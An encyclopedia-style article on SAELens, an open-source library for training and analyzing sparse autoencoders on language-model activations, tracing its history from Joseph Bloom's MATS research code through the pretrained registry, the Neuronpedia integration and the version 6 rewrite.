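# SAELens: an open-source library for training and analyzing sparse autoencoders

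## Sparse autoencoders and the MATS code that became SAELens (winter 2023–24)

SAELens is an open-source Python library for training, loading and studying sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small neural networks that break the internal state of a language model into parts a person may be able to interpret. It belongs to Decode Research, which also runs Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing those parts. The library's README, *SAELens* (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024), lists Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin as maintainers. By January 2026 Chanin was the one actively developing it, according to the Neuronpedia blog post *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026).

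The library began as research code that Bloom wrote in the winter of 2023–24 while taking part in MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a program that pairs newer researchers with mentors in AI safety.

### Neurons, superposition and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the network, it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the standard design, each token has one running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Bloom worked on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its residual stream has 768 numbers per token, and twelve layers add to it in turn.

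One could try to understand such a network by studying each neuron, a single unit that outputs one number. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explained that this works poorly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the small model they studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The cause may be superposition, a hypothesized way for a network to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept gets its own direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. This can work when only a few concepts are present at a time, because their directions then seldom interfere.

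Bricken and colleagues tried to train a language model whose neurons each respond to one thing, but gave up for a reason that a toy case illustrates. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common situations A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model is right about A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that responds to two situations. Bricken and colleagues instead left the language model as it was and trained a second network to find the directions afterwards. Another group had independently arrived at the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), and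 reported that it took orders of magnitude less compute than training the original models.

### The ReLU autoencoder and how to judge one

That second network is the SAE. It takes in an activation $x$ and tries to give back the same activation, after passing it through a much longer list of numbers, most of which must be zero. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder computes the list and a decoder turns it back into an activation:

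$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $f_i(x)$ is the strength of one feature on this token, and column $i$ of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is therefore a sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a fixed offset $b_d$. Training adjusts the two matrices and the two biases, while the language model's own weights stay fixed, so as to make this loss small:

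$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is proportional to the sum of the feature strengths and drives most of them to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Bricken and colleagues also fixed the length of each direction at one. Without a constraint on length, training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to match, without making the strengths sparser.

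A low value of this loss isn't really what anyone wants. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) complained that the field had no good measure of interpretability, so it was hard to know whether training was improving the right thing. He watched several substitutes:

- L0 is the average number of features active per token. Lower usually means easier to interpret, and worse reconstruction.
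- A dead feature never, or almost never, becomes active. ReLU is flat below zero, so a feature whose input is negative on every token gets no training signal and stays dead. It is wasted capacity.
- A dense feature is active on more than about one token in 100. Dense features help reconstruction a great deal and mostly make no sense to a person looking at them.
- Cross-entropy loss measures how well the language model predicts the next token: it is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually comes. To test an SAE, one puts $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, lets the remaining layers run, and sees how much this loss rises.

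A weaker L1 penalty leaves fewer dead features but more dense ones, and Bloom described avoiding both at once as "a bit of an art form". He relied mainly on a log-scale histogram of how often each feature fires. In a good histogram, most features fire between once in 100,000 tokens and once in 1,000.

### The MATS repository

Bloom wrote in the README of *MATS SAE Training* that he had not planned to share the code, but was tidying it up because other people had told him it was useful. He said of the tests, "I have no idea whether they are currently working!" The repository had one folder for the training code and another for a tool that made feature dashboards, pages that show the texts on which a feature is most active and the output tokens it promotes. Callum McDougall had written the tool as a reproduction of Anthropic's, and Bloom adapted it with permission.

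To start a training run, the user filled in a single configuration object, `LanguageModelSAERunnerConfig`, and passed it to a single function. The object specified the language model, the dataset, the size of the SAE, the training settings and the hook point, a named place in the model where code can read or change activations. The hook points came from TransformerLens, a Python library that runs language models with hook points throughout. For example, `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream just before block 8, counting from 0.

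Tokens from the same text have related activations, so a batch drawn from a single text would be a poor sample. The code therefore ran the language model on many texts, stored the activations in a buffer, shuffled them, and trained the SAE on batches of 4,096. With the README's settings, the buffer held activations from 128 × 32 texts of 128 tokens each. That is 524,288 activations, or about 1.6 gigabytes for GPT-2 small. Whenever the SAE had trained on half of them, the code refilled the buffer and shuffled again. It never used an activation twice, so Bloom did not worry much about overfitting.

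The session loader was the part of the code meant for other people to use. Given the path to a saved SAE, it returned the language model the SAE belonged to, the SAE itself, and a source of fresh tokens and activations from the training dataset. SAE weights are of little use to someone who doesn't know which model, hook point and data they go with, and the loader set these up in one call. The same loading code reappeared in *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, an early page for the `sae-lens` package.

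### Twelve SAEs for GPT-2 small

On 2 February 2024 Bloom released twelve SAEs he had trained with this code, one for the residual stream at each layer of GPT-2 small. He put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as *GPT2-Small-SAEs*. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy mentored him, and Manifund's regranting program, its donors, and Lightspeed Grants funded the work.

Each of the twelve SAEs was trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ and an L1 coefficient of 8 × 10⁻⁵. The expansion factor, the number of features divided by the length of the activation, was 32.

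Bloom was most pleased with the speed. A week earlier, training an SAE with about 50,000 features on a billion tokens had taken him 20 hours and cost perhaps $10. (Elsewhere in the same post he gave the time as "12+ hours".) Now an SAE with about 25,000 features took 3 hours on 300 million tokens and did about as well on reconstruction and L0. The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* notes that the compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features times the number of training steps. Half the features and three tenths of the tokens require 6.7 times less compute, which matches the drop from 20 hours to 3. The speedup therefore came from training a smaller SAE on fewer tokens rather than from faster code.

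He credited three changes. The first was ghost gradients, a method for reviving dead features. The second was a learning-rate warmup, which starts training with small steps; Conmy had found it kept features from dying early. The third was to start the bias $b_d$ at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. This seemed to prevent dense features, though Bloom suspected the ordinary mean would have worked as well.

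Some rows from his results follow. "Loss" is GPT-2 small's cross-entropy loss when that one SAE's output replaces the activation. Without any SAE, the loss is 3.3.

| Layer | Variance explained | L0 | Features alive | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.24 | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 25.75 | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 95.77% | 33.14 | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 8 | 92.57% | 65.47 | 100% | 3.45 |
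| 9 | 92.05% | 71.10 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59.16 | 100% | 3.57 |

At layer 8, the encoder turns the activation's 768 numbers into 768 × 32 = 24,576 feature strengths. The SAE's two matrices and two biases have about 37.8 million parameters in total. All twelve SAEs together have about 453 million, more than three times as many as GPT-2 small. On an average token, 65 features are active, or 0.27%. The decoder adds up those 65 directions and returns 768 numbers, which account for about 93% of the variance in the original activations. When these numbers replace the original activations, GPT-2's loss rises from 3.3 to 3.45, which means it gives the correct next token about 14% less probability, on a geometric average.

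If each of the 24,576 features fired on one token in 1,000, the top of Bloom's healthy range, L0 would be only about 25. Well over half of the activity at layer 8 must therefore come from features that fire more often than that.

Bloom's examples of features included one at layer 2 that promoted the first names of presidents, one at layer 5 for short stretches of text expressing thanks or apology, and one at layer 10 for violence and conflict. He offered them as anecdotes because he had not yet analyzed the SAEs at length. Johnny Lin soon uploaded the features to Neuronpedia, where anyone could view them.

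The loss figures were more disputed. In the accompanying training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, Bloom warned against a popular way of presenting them, a score that runs from 0 when the activation is deleted to 1 when it is intact. Deleting the residual stream severely damages the model, so nearly any SAE looks good by comparison. If deletion left GPT-2 guessing evenly among its 50,257 possible tokens, its loss would be 10.8, and even the worst SAE in the table, at layer 11, would score 0.96.

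A commenter on the release post found the raw numbers worrying too. He pointed out that a rise of 0.3 is roughly the gap between Pythia 410M and Pythia 2.8B, a model in the same family about seven times larger. The comparison is loose, because the Pythia figures come from a different dataset and tokenizer, but Bloom accepted the point and said he should claim only that the scores were good compared with his own previous results. Bloom, a former computational biologist, liked to compare SAEs to DNA sequencing, and he now applied the analogy to his own results, saying that the bacterium dies if one or two base pairs are wrong.

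Whether such a loss matters depends on what the SAE is for. One participant in the discussion argued that explaining a narrow task, or monitoring a model, doesn't require an SAE that preserves performance on all text. Another replied that on a narrow enough set of texts, almost any decomposition reconstructs the activations perfectly, including ones that explain nothing, so the features can't be trusted unless the SAE reconstructs activations well on text in general. The reply seems right for anyone who hopes to predict how a model will behave on new inputs. It applies less to someone who only wants a feature that flags a particular topic, because that feature can be tested directly.

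These SAEs also worked poorly on texts longer than 128 tokens. Another commenter re-ran the evaluation and got a loss of 6.45 at layer 1, against Bloom's 3.33. Logan Riggs, another SAE researcher, found that Bloom had trained and tested on 128-token sequences, while the commenter had used longer texts. The commenter's results matched Bloom's once the texts were cut to 128 tokens. This is probably because GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the text, and the SAEs had not been trained on the later positions. Anyone who ran one on a full page of text would have got bad results without any warning.

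L0 rose from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9. Bloom passed on Georg Lang's explanation that a fixed L1 coefficient encourages sparsity less in later layers because activations are larger there. Squared error grows with the square of activation size, while the L1 penalty grows only in proportion to it. But one reader quoted a line of the training code that divided the squared error by the size of the activation, which would make both terms grow in proportion and remove the imbalance. The rise may simply reflect later layers representing more things at once, which Bloom also thought plausible.

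### Ghost gradients and the bug

Before January 2024, the usual fix for dead features was resampling. Researchers periodically paused training, found the features that had not fired for a long time, and reset them to point at activations the SAE was reconstructing badly. Bloom disliked resampling because the loss jumped after each reset and took a long time to settle. The January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* offered ghost gradients as a replacement, a method that adds a term to the loss at each training step.

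1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the residual $x - \hat{x}$, the part of the activation it failed to reconstruct.
2. Run it again using only the dead features, with an exponential in place of ReLU.
3. Scale the output of this second run to half the length of the residual.
4. Take the squared error between the scaled output and the residual, rescale it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

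This works because of the exponential. Write $z$ for the encoder's output for one feature before ReLU. For a dead feature $z$ is negative, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is zero and has zero gradient, which leaves training no signal to revive the feature. But $e^z$ is positive and increasing everywhere. Because step 3 keeps the output shorter than its target, training tends to push $z$ up, toward the point where the feature fires again, and the feature's direction turns toward something the SAE had been missing. Bloom applied this to any feature that had not fired for 5,000 steps, or about 20 million tokens. Anthropic's threshold was 2 million tokens.

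Within a day of the release, a reader noticed that Bloom's code computed $e^{\mathrm{ReLU}(z)}$ instead of $e^z$. For a dead feature, $z$ is negative and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is 0, so $e^{\mathrm{ReLU}(z)}$ stays at 1 as $z$ changes and its gradient with respect to $z$ is zero. The dead features' decoder directions could still change, but the encoder weights that decide whether a feature fires received no gradient, so the method could not work as intended.

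Bloom had credited ghost gradients for the SAEs having few dead features, so he ran ablations, training with and without the parts in question, to find the actual cause. In a second update, he reported that the SAEs were still good, and that later layers had few dead features mainly because he had cut the number of features from about 50,000 to about 25,000, since smaller SAEs have fewer dead features anyway. He had made the cut after he thought ghost gradients were working, which kept him from noticing that they weren't. The results table fits this explanation. Every feature was alive from layer 6 up, but 14% to 20% were dead in layers 0 to 3, where the SAEs were presumably still larger than necessary. If ghost gradients had worked, they should have revived many of these. The saving in training time was still real, because it came from the smaller SAE and the shorter run.

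With the bug fixed, Bloom found fewer dead features, and he promised to update the library. Anthropic was already becoming less enthusiastic about ghost gradients. The February 2024 issue of its *Circuits Updates* reported a bug in Anthropic's implementation, which had treated every feature as dead at the start of training. Oddly, removing the bug made the training loss worse. Anthropic's researchers had seen large gains from ghost gradients in one-layer models but little difference in larger ones. By April Anthropic used neither ghost gradients nor resampling, because other changes to its training had brought dead features below 1%. SAELens kept ghost gradients as an option for longer, but its developers eventually removed it.

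## A shared library with a registry of published SAEs and a link to Neuronpedia (2024 to mid-2025)

Version 0.1.0 of Bloom's `sae-lens` appeared on PyPI, the public index from which people install Python packages, on 6 April 2024, according to the release list in piwheels' *sae-lens*.

### From research code to package

Safety CLI, a company that checks Python packages for security flaws, keeps a copy of the project's change log. The earliest entries have labels such as "halfway-to-toy-models" and "idk, probs good", and one fixes a typo that had discarded half of the activations. Mistakes like this and the ghost-gradient bug are easy to miss because the SAE still trains and produces plausible features.

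Bloom got the unit tests working, set up a service to run them on new changes, and moved his own research out of the main repository. David Chanin then did much of the engineering. He added type checking, tests for the activation buffer and the training step, and a guide for contributors, and he set up the package under its new name. Other people also sent in fixes, including Lucy Farnik, who corrected an edge case in how the buffer was shuffled. By 19 April the library had a basic tutorial on training an SAE.

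Chanin also automated the releases with a tool that sets the next version number based on the label on each change. A bug fix raises the last part of the number, a new feature raises the middle part, and a change that can break users' code raises the first part. After merging the rewrite that became version 3, the developers needed three more commits to trigger the release. One has the note "apparently we need a newline" in Safety CLI's copy of the log.

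Version 3.0.0 came out on 28 May 2024. It was the 26th release in under eight weeks and the third major version in about a month, so code written in April could easily fail in June. Breaking changes then became rarer. Version 4 followed in October, version 5 in November, and version 6, which restructured the training code, in July 2025.

Bloom and Chanin were the first maintainers, according to PyPI's *SAE Lens* for version 0.6.0 in April 2024. They were still the only maintainers listed in *SAE Lens*, the README for version 3.0.0 (Bloom and Chanin, 2024). That July, Curt Tigges co-wrote a new tutorial on switching features off and steering a model by turning them up. He was later listed in the README as an author, and then as a maintainer. Anthony Duong was also listed as a maintainer by version 6, and in October 2025 he was suggesting changes to Chanin's code.

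### The pretrained registry

Bloom's session loader needed the path to a saved SAE, so the user had to find and download the file first. In spring 2024 Bloom began a replacement, `from_pretrained()`, and Chanin finished it. They modeled it on the TransformerLens function that loads a language model by name.

The function depends on a registry, a text file called `pretrained_saes.yaml` that comes with the library. Each entry describes one release, meaning a published set of SAEs. It gives the language model, the Hugging Face repository that holds the weights, and the conversion function, if the files need one. It then lists each SAE in the set with its ID, its location in the repository and, if Neuronpedia hosts it, its Neuronpedia ID.

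Suppose a user asks for the release `gpt2-small-res-jb` and the SAE ID `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, which is Bloom's SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Loading then goes as follows:

1. SAELens looks up the release and finds the repository, `jbloom/GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted`.
2. It looks up the SAE ID within that release and finds the right folder.
3. It downloads the configuration and the weights.
4. If another group's code produced the files, a loader renames and rearranges the weights and rewrites the configuration in SAELens's terms.
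5. It builds an SAE of the right architecture and size, fills in the weights, and moves it to the processor the user chose.

Early versions of the function also returned the original configuration and, where available, a record of how often each feature fires. Bloom and colleagues said they included the configuration to help debug older SAEs. In version 6, the function returns only the SAE.

Step 4 is the most likely to go wrong. In the February 2024 discussion of his GPT-2 SAEs, Bloom said he had loaded another researcher's weights into his own code and at first got very bad reconstruction. He suspected that the two programs handled the decoder bias $b_d$ differently. But both programs subtracted it from the input, and Bloom's correction helped with only some of the SAEs, so the discussion ended without an explanation.

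Scale is another common difference. Some groups multiply every activation by a constant $c$ before training, so that activations have a standard average length. An SAE trained this way expects $cx$, and a user who gives it $x$ will get the wrong features. One can avoid this by folding the constant into the weights. The encoder computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(cx - b_d) + b_e\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(cW_e(x - b_d/c) + b_e\big)$$

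so multiplying $W_e$ by $c$ and dividing $b_d$ by $c$ gives the same feature strengths from the raw activation. Dividing $W_d$ by $c$ as well returns the reconstruction to the original scale. Version 3.12.4, of July 2024, could read such constants from the registry and fold them in, according to Safety CLI's *Sae-lens*.

Later that month the maintainers added OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small and a set for Pythia 70M. On 5 August they added a far larger collection from Google DeepMind. *Gemma Scope* (2024), co-written by Bloom's mentor Neel Nanda, presented SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of the language models Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for some layers of the 27B model. It cited the cost of training such a suite as one reason research outside industry had been limited. Through the registry, people who could not afford that training could load one of these SAEs with a single call.

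Later additions to the registry include SAEs for Meta's Llama models from the interpretability company Goodfire. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes them as the SAEs behind Goodfire's commercial interface. SAELens added a loader for them on 27 October 2025 (SAELens, *Releases*, 2025). The registry also includes Gemma Scope 2, DeepMind's suite for the Gemma 3 models, and several sets that Chanin trained and published in *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*.

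| Release | Example of an SAE ID | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `gpt2-small-res-jb` | `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` | Bloom's GPT-2 small SAEs |
| `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical` | `layer_12/width_16k/canonical` | Gemma Scope, residual stream of Gemma 2 2B |
| `gemma-2-2b-res-matryoshka-dc` | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | Chanin's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B |
| `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-res` | `layer_17_width_16k_l0_medium` | Gemma Scope 2, chat version of Gemma 3 4B |

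The IDs don't follow a single scheme, so users have to look them up in the documentation. Bloom and Chanin used the name of the hook point as the ID, while the Gemma Scope IDs give the layer, the approximate number of features and, in the newer suite, a rough level of L0.

SAELens can also load SAEs that aren't in the registry. If a user trained an SAE with SAELens and uploaded it to Hugging Face, `from_pretrained()` accepts the repository's name in place of a release and the path to the SAE in place of an ID. Such repositories usually carry the tag "saelens", which comes from a line in the README, as in Chanin's test repository, *SAEs for use with the SAELens library*. The tag helps people find SAEs, but a tagged repository may contain no weights, as with the landing page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2*. For files in other formats, Bloom and colleagues explain how to write a custom loader and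 ask users to contribute good ones to the library.

### Running a model with an SAE inside it

Loading an SAE gives the user an encoder and a decoder. To find out what a feature does, the user also has to change it while the language model is running. `HookedSAETransformer` is designed for this. It extends `HookedTransformer`, the TransformerLens class that holds a language model.

The new class began in TransformerLens. Bloom had asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, to take over as that library's main maintainer, and Meyer started in April 2024. Meyer announced in *TransformerLens 2.0* that the class had been added during his first month and removed "at the last minute", and directed its users to SAELens. Connor Kissane co-authored the change that added the class to SAELens in version 3.

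A hook point normally passes the activation $x$ on unchanged. `HookedSAETransformer` puts an SAE at the hook point, so later layers receive the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead. The user can attach the SAE for one run or leave it in place until a reset. The SAE also has its own hook points. With an SAE at `blocks.12.hook_resid_post`, for example, code can record the feature strengths at `blocks.12.hook_resid_post.hook_sae_acts_post`, set one to zero, or increase one.

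SAELens' *Usage Guide* warns that TransformerLens, by default, processes a model's weights in ways that preserve its predictions but alter its activations. Most SAEs were trained on the raw activations, so the user should load the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing`. With the ordinary loading function, the model would still write fluent text, and nothing would show that the features were wrong.

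The SAE's own error is a bigger problem. Write $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Suppose feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, and the user switches it off. The later layers then receive

$$\hat{x} - f_i d_i = x - e - f_i d_i$$

The feature's contribution is gone, as the user intended, but so is $e$, which the user may not have thought about. If the model's answer changes, either removal could be the cause.

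SAELens has an option, `use_error_term`, that adds $e$ back. If the user changes nothing, the output is $\hat{x} + e = x$, and the model behaves exactly as it would without the SAE. If the user switches off feature $i$, the later layers receive

$$\hat{x} - f_i d_i + e = x - f_i d_i$$

Now only the feature is removed. This works because SAELens computes $e$ from the unmodified reconstruction. If it computed $e$ after the change, the error term would add the feature back.

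For example, suppose $x = (3, 4)$. One feature points along the first axis with strength 2.8, and another points along the second with strength 3.5, so $\hat{x} = (2.8, 3.5)$ and $e = (0.2, 0.5)$. Switching off the first feature gives $(0, 3.5)$ without the error term and $(0.2, 4)$ with it. Without the error term, the second number also falls from 4 to 3.5, even though the user changed only the first feature.

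An SAE's reconstruction error can easily be larger than the contribution of a single feature. Bloom's SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small leaves about 7.4% of the variance unexplained. Its 65 active features account for the other 92.6%, or about 1.4% each if they contributed equally and at right angles to one another. By this rough measure, leaving out the error changes the activation five times as much as switching off an average feature. Leaving out the error also raises the model's loss from 3.3 to 3.45 before the user switches off any features. The user can compare later results against 3.45 instead of 3.3, but the model may react differently to a missing feature when the error is missing too.

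If $e$ contains some of the concept under study, including the error term will make the experiment understate how much that concept matters. In the example, the first number ends at 0.2 rather than 0 because the SAE had captured only part of what lay in that direction. Leaving the term off is better for testing whether the features are sufficient by themselves, but including it seems the better default for isolating the effect of one feature. SAELens gives the error its own hook point, so a user can remove it and measure what it contributed.

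None of this requires TransformerLens. The SAEs are ordinary modules in PyTorch, the standard Python library for neural networks, and `encode()` and `decode()` accept any activations of the right length. With Hugging Face Transformers, the most common library for running open models, the user registers a function on one layer, runs the text, saves the layer's output, and passes it to `encode()`. The user must match the locations by hand because the libraries name them differently. Counting layers from 0, `blocks.12.hook_resid_post` is the output of layer 12, while `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` is the input to layer 8, which is the output of layer 7.

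The procedure is similar in nnsight, a library for reading and changing a model's internals. The guide's example switches off the ten strongest features on each token and writes the decoded result back into the model without the error term. To keep that term, the user would have to subtract the SAE's unmodified reconstruction from the original activation and add the modified one.

For Gemma 3, which `HookedTransformer` does not support, the SAELens guide offers `SAETransformerBridge`. It has the same functions, but it is still in beta and needs version 3 of TransformerLens.

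### The link with Neuronpedia

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it became a game, with pixel art and an item shop, in which players wrote explanations of neurons. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's, but Lin decided that the game served only one narrow research question.

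After Bloom released his SAEs in February 2024, Lin uploaded the first 3,000 or so features from each layer to Neuronpedia and named the set RES-JB, for "residuals by Joseph Bloom". With Bloom's guidance, he dropped the game and relaunched the site in March as a platform for SAE research, which *Announcing Neuronpedia* introduced. Lin worked on it full-time with a one-year grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, while Bloom helped with direction and product decisions. Visitors could search the features and test one on their own text, which is a useful check because the texts that activate a feature most strongly can mislead people about what it responds to in general.

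Lin had meanwhile written code for Bloom's repository that generated dashboards and uploaded them to Neuronpedia. The first PyPI release already included this code. It processed an SAE in batches and could resume after an interruption. It left out features that fired too rarely and uploaded empty placeholders for dead ones. By July 2024, the SAELens tutorials used a separate package, SAEDashboard, for this job.

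For Bloom's layer 0 SAE, Neuronpedia computed the dashboards from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. In that sample, a feature that fires on one token in 1,000 would be active about 3,100 times. One that fires on one token in 100,000, the bottom of Bloom's healthy range, would be active only about 31 times, so its label would rest on very little evidence.

In April 2024, SAELens added functions to fetch a feature's data from Neuronpedia and to create a list of features there. According to Safety CLI, since version 4.1.1 in November 2024, an SAE's configuration has included its Neuronpedia ID regardless of how the user reads the configuration. A script can use this ID to open a feature's dashboard.

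The ID is necessary because the two projects use different names. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* explains that the site calls Bloom's SAE for layer 9 `GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB`. Neuronpedia groups SAEs of the same kind into a "set" and calls one or more sets published together a "release". Bloom's twelve SAEs are a set on Neuronpedia but a release in SAELens.

Neuronpedia's page for an SAE shows how to load it. The page for *gpt2-small · 0-res-jb*, for example, lists the Hugging Face location, the hook point, and a context size of 128 tokens, and has a "How To Load" button. In February 2024, a commenter who didn't know the context size tested Bloom's SAEs on longer texts and got alarming results. SAELens now also stores the context size with the SAE, but users still have to check it.

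### Decode Research

SAELens stayed on Bloom's personal GitHub account until 2025. By 27 October 2025 it had moved to Decode Research's account, and version 6.19.0 updated the addresses in the documentation. A fundraising page, *Decode*, is for donations to "Neuronpedia, SAELens, and more" and lists Ashgro Inc as the project's host. Chanin is among the donors.

That same day, version 6.20.0 added support for a new kind of SAE and put the Neuronpedia entries into the registry, in a single change with Chanin and Lin as co-authors. The contributors also fixed encoder weights that the code had failed to initialize, and added a scaling factor and an end-to-end comparison with the original implementation.

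In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues wrote that Neuronpedia used SAELens heavily and that the Neuronpedia blog would begin covering the library's updates. At the time, Neuronpedia was finishing its dashboards for Gemma Scope 2, which has more than 64 million features across ten models, compared with 294,912 features in the twelve SAEs that Bloom released in 2024.

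## The version 6 rewrite and newer kinds of SAE (July 2025 to 2026)

SAELens 6.0.0 came out on 14 July 2025, after five release candidates, the first of which dates to April according to piwheels. It changed how users configure and train an SAE, so most training scripts written for version 5 needed editing.

### What the rewrite changed

An SAE's architecture is the rule that determines which features are active, and different rules need different settings. For example, Chanin (2025) noted in *Refactor arch configs*, a draft of the new design, that an SAE with an L1 penalty has an L1 coefficient, a JumpReLU SAE has an L0 coefficient, and a TopK SAE has neither. Version 6 therefore gives each architecture its own configuration class, with only the options that apply to it.

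The rewrite also separated training from the code that runs the language model. The new `SAETrainer` accepts any source that yields batches of vectors of the right length. The SAELens guide to extending the library includes a sketch for a vision model, where each vector belongs to an image patch instead of a token.

Training and use now have separate classes too. For instance, `TopKTrainingSAE` computes the loss, while `TopKSAE` is the finished SAE that other people load. The developers expected most users to load SAEs rather than train them, so they simplified `from_pretrained()`. Older code written to receive three results from it still runs, but with a warning.

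Version 6 removed many options, which the developers list in the SAELens migration guide. They removed ghost gradients and the option to start the decoder bias $b_d$ at the geometric median, so it now always starts at zero. Bloom had credited both changes, along with learning-rate warmup, for his fast GPT-2 training runs in 2024. Warmup is still an option, though the current tutorial sets it to zero steps. The developers also removed the option to divide the squared error by the size of the activation.

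Another removed option fixed the length of each feature's direction. The L1 penalty now takes the length into account:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

This serves the same purpose as the fixed length did. Chanin wrote in the draft that doing otherwise was "basically always wrong".

To move a training script to version 6, a user had to:

- put the SAE's options in a nested `sae` section and the logging options in a `logger` section;
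- give the number of features directly instead of an expansion factor;
- set `k` for a TopK SAE as an option of its own;
- call a new script when training from the command line.

Version 6.12.3, released in late September, fixed the conversion of TopK SAEs saved with earlier versions of the library, according to the SAELens release notes.

### A training run from start to finish

The migration guide's example trains an SAE on `tiny-stories-1L-21M`, a one-layer model trained on simple children's stories. The run uses 100 million tokens in batches of 4,096, which makes about 24,400 training steps. It goes as follows:

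1. The user chooses the model and the hook point, here `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out`. Activations there have 1,024 numbers, and the SAE has 16,384 features.
2. SAELens runs the model on 16 texts of 512 tokens at a time and collects 8,192 activations, enough for two batches. It can stream the texts from Hugging Face, so training starts without a long download.
3. It shuffles the activations in a buffer.
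4. The trainer takes a batch, computes the loss, and adjusts the SAE's weights with Adam, a standard optimizer.
5. At regular intervals it sends L0, the reconstruction error, the number of dead features and other measurements to Weights & Biases, a service for tracking training runs.
6. If the user asks for checkpoints, it saves the state of the run along the way. Since version 6.17.0, in October 2025, a user can resume from one, as the SAELens release notes record.
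7. At the end, `save_inference_model()` writes out the finished SAE.

The buffer in step 3 still emits half of its contents between refills, as in Bloom's original code. In the developers' example for a GPT-2 text classifier, it holds 32,768 activations from 128 texts of 256 tokens, and each round emits 16,384 of them in four batches of 4,096. Even the first batches contain about 32 tokens from each of the 128 texts, whereas a batch would come from just 16 texts without the buffer. Each activation has an even chance of leaving in each round, so about one in a thousand remains after ten rounds. Later batches therefore mix activations from texts that the model processed at quite different times.

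The developers estimate in SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* that training a decent SAE for a real language model takes hours on one A100, a data-center GPU. They also warn that SAEs often train poorly in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and say they don't know why.

### TopK and BatchTopK

The original ReLU SAE underestimates the strength of active features, a weakness called shrinkage. Suppose one feature, with a direction of length one, should have strength $a$. Training favors the strength $f$ that minimizes $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is $f = a - \lambda/2$. The penalty $\lambda f$, which turns off unwanted features, therefore also weakens the features the SAE needs.

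TopK SAEs do without the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper from OpenAI, proposed them as a way to control sparsity directly. Write $z = W_e(x - b_d) + b_e$ for the encoder's output before the architecture's rule applies. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}_k(z)$$

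In a TopK SAE, the user sets L0 by choosing $k$, with no coefficient to tune. But every token gets the same number of features, whether it is a comma or a word with several meanings. The SAELens developers now label TopK a legacy architecture and recommend BatchTopK or JumpReLU.

BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active features per token. In a batch of $B$ tokens, it pools all the feature strengths and keeps the $B \times k$ largest. With 4,096 tokens and $k = 64$, it keeps 262,144 strengths, or one in 256 for an SAE with 16,384 features. Because $k$ is an average, it need not be a whole number, and SAELens has accepted fractions since September 2025.

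For example, with $k = 2$, one token might have candidate strengths of 9, 7, 5 and 1, and another might have 4, 2, 1 and 0. TopK keeps 9 and 7 for the first token, and 4 and 2 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest across both tokens, 9, 7, 5 and 4, so the first token gets three features and the second gets one.

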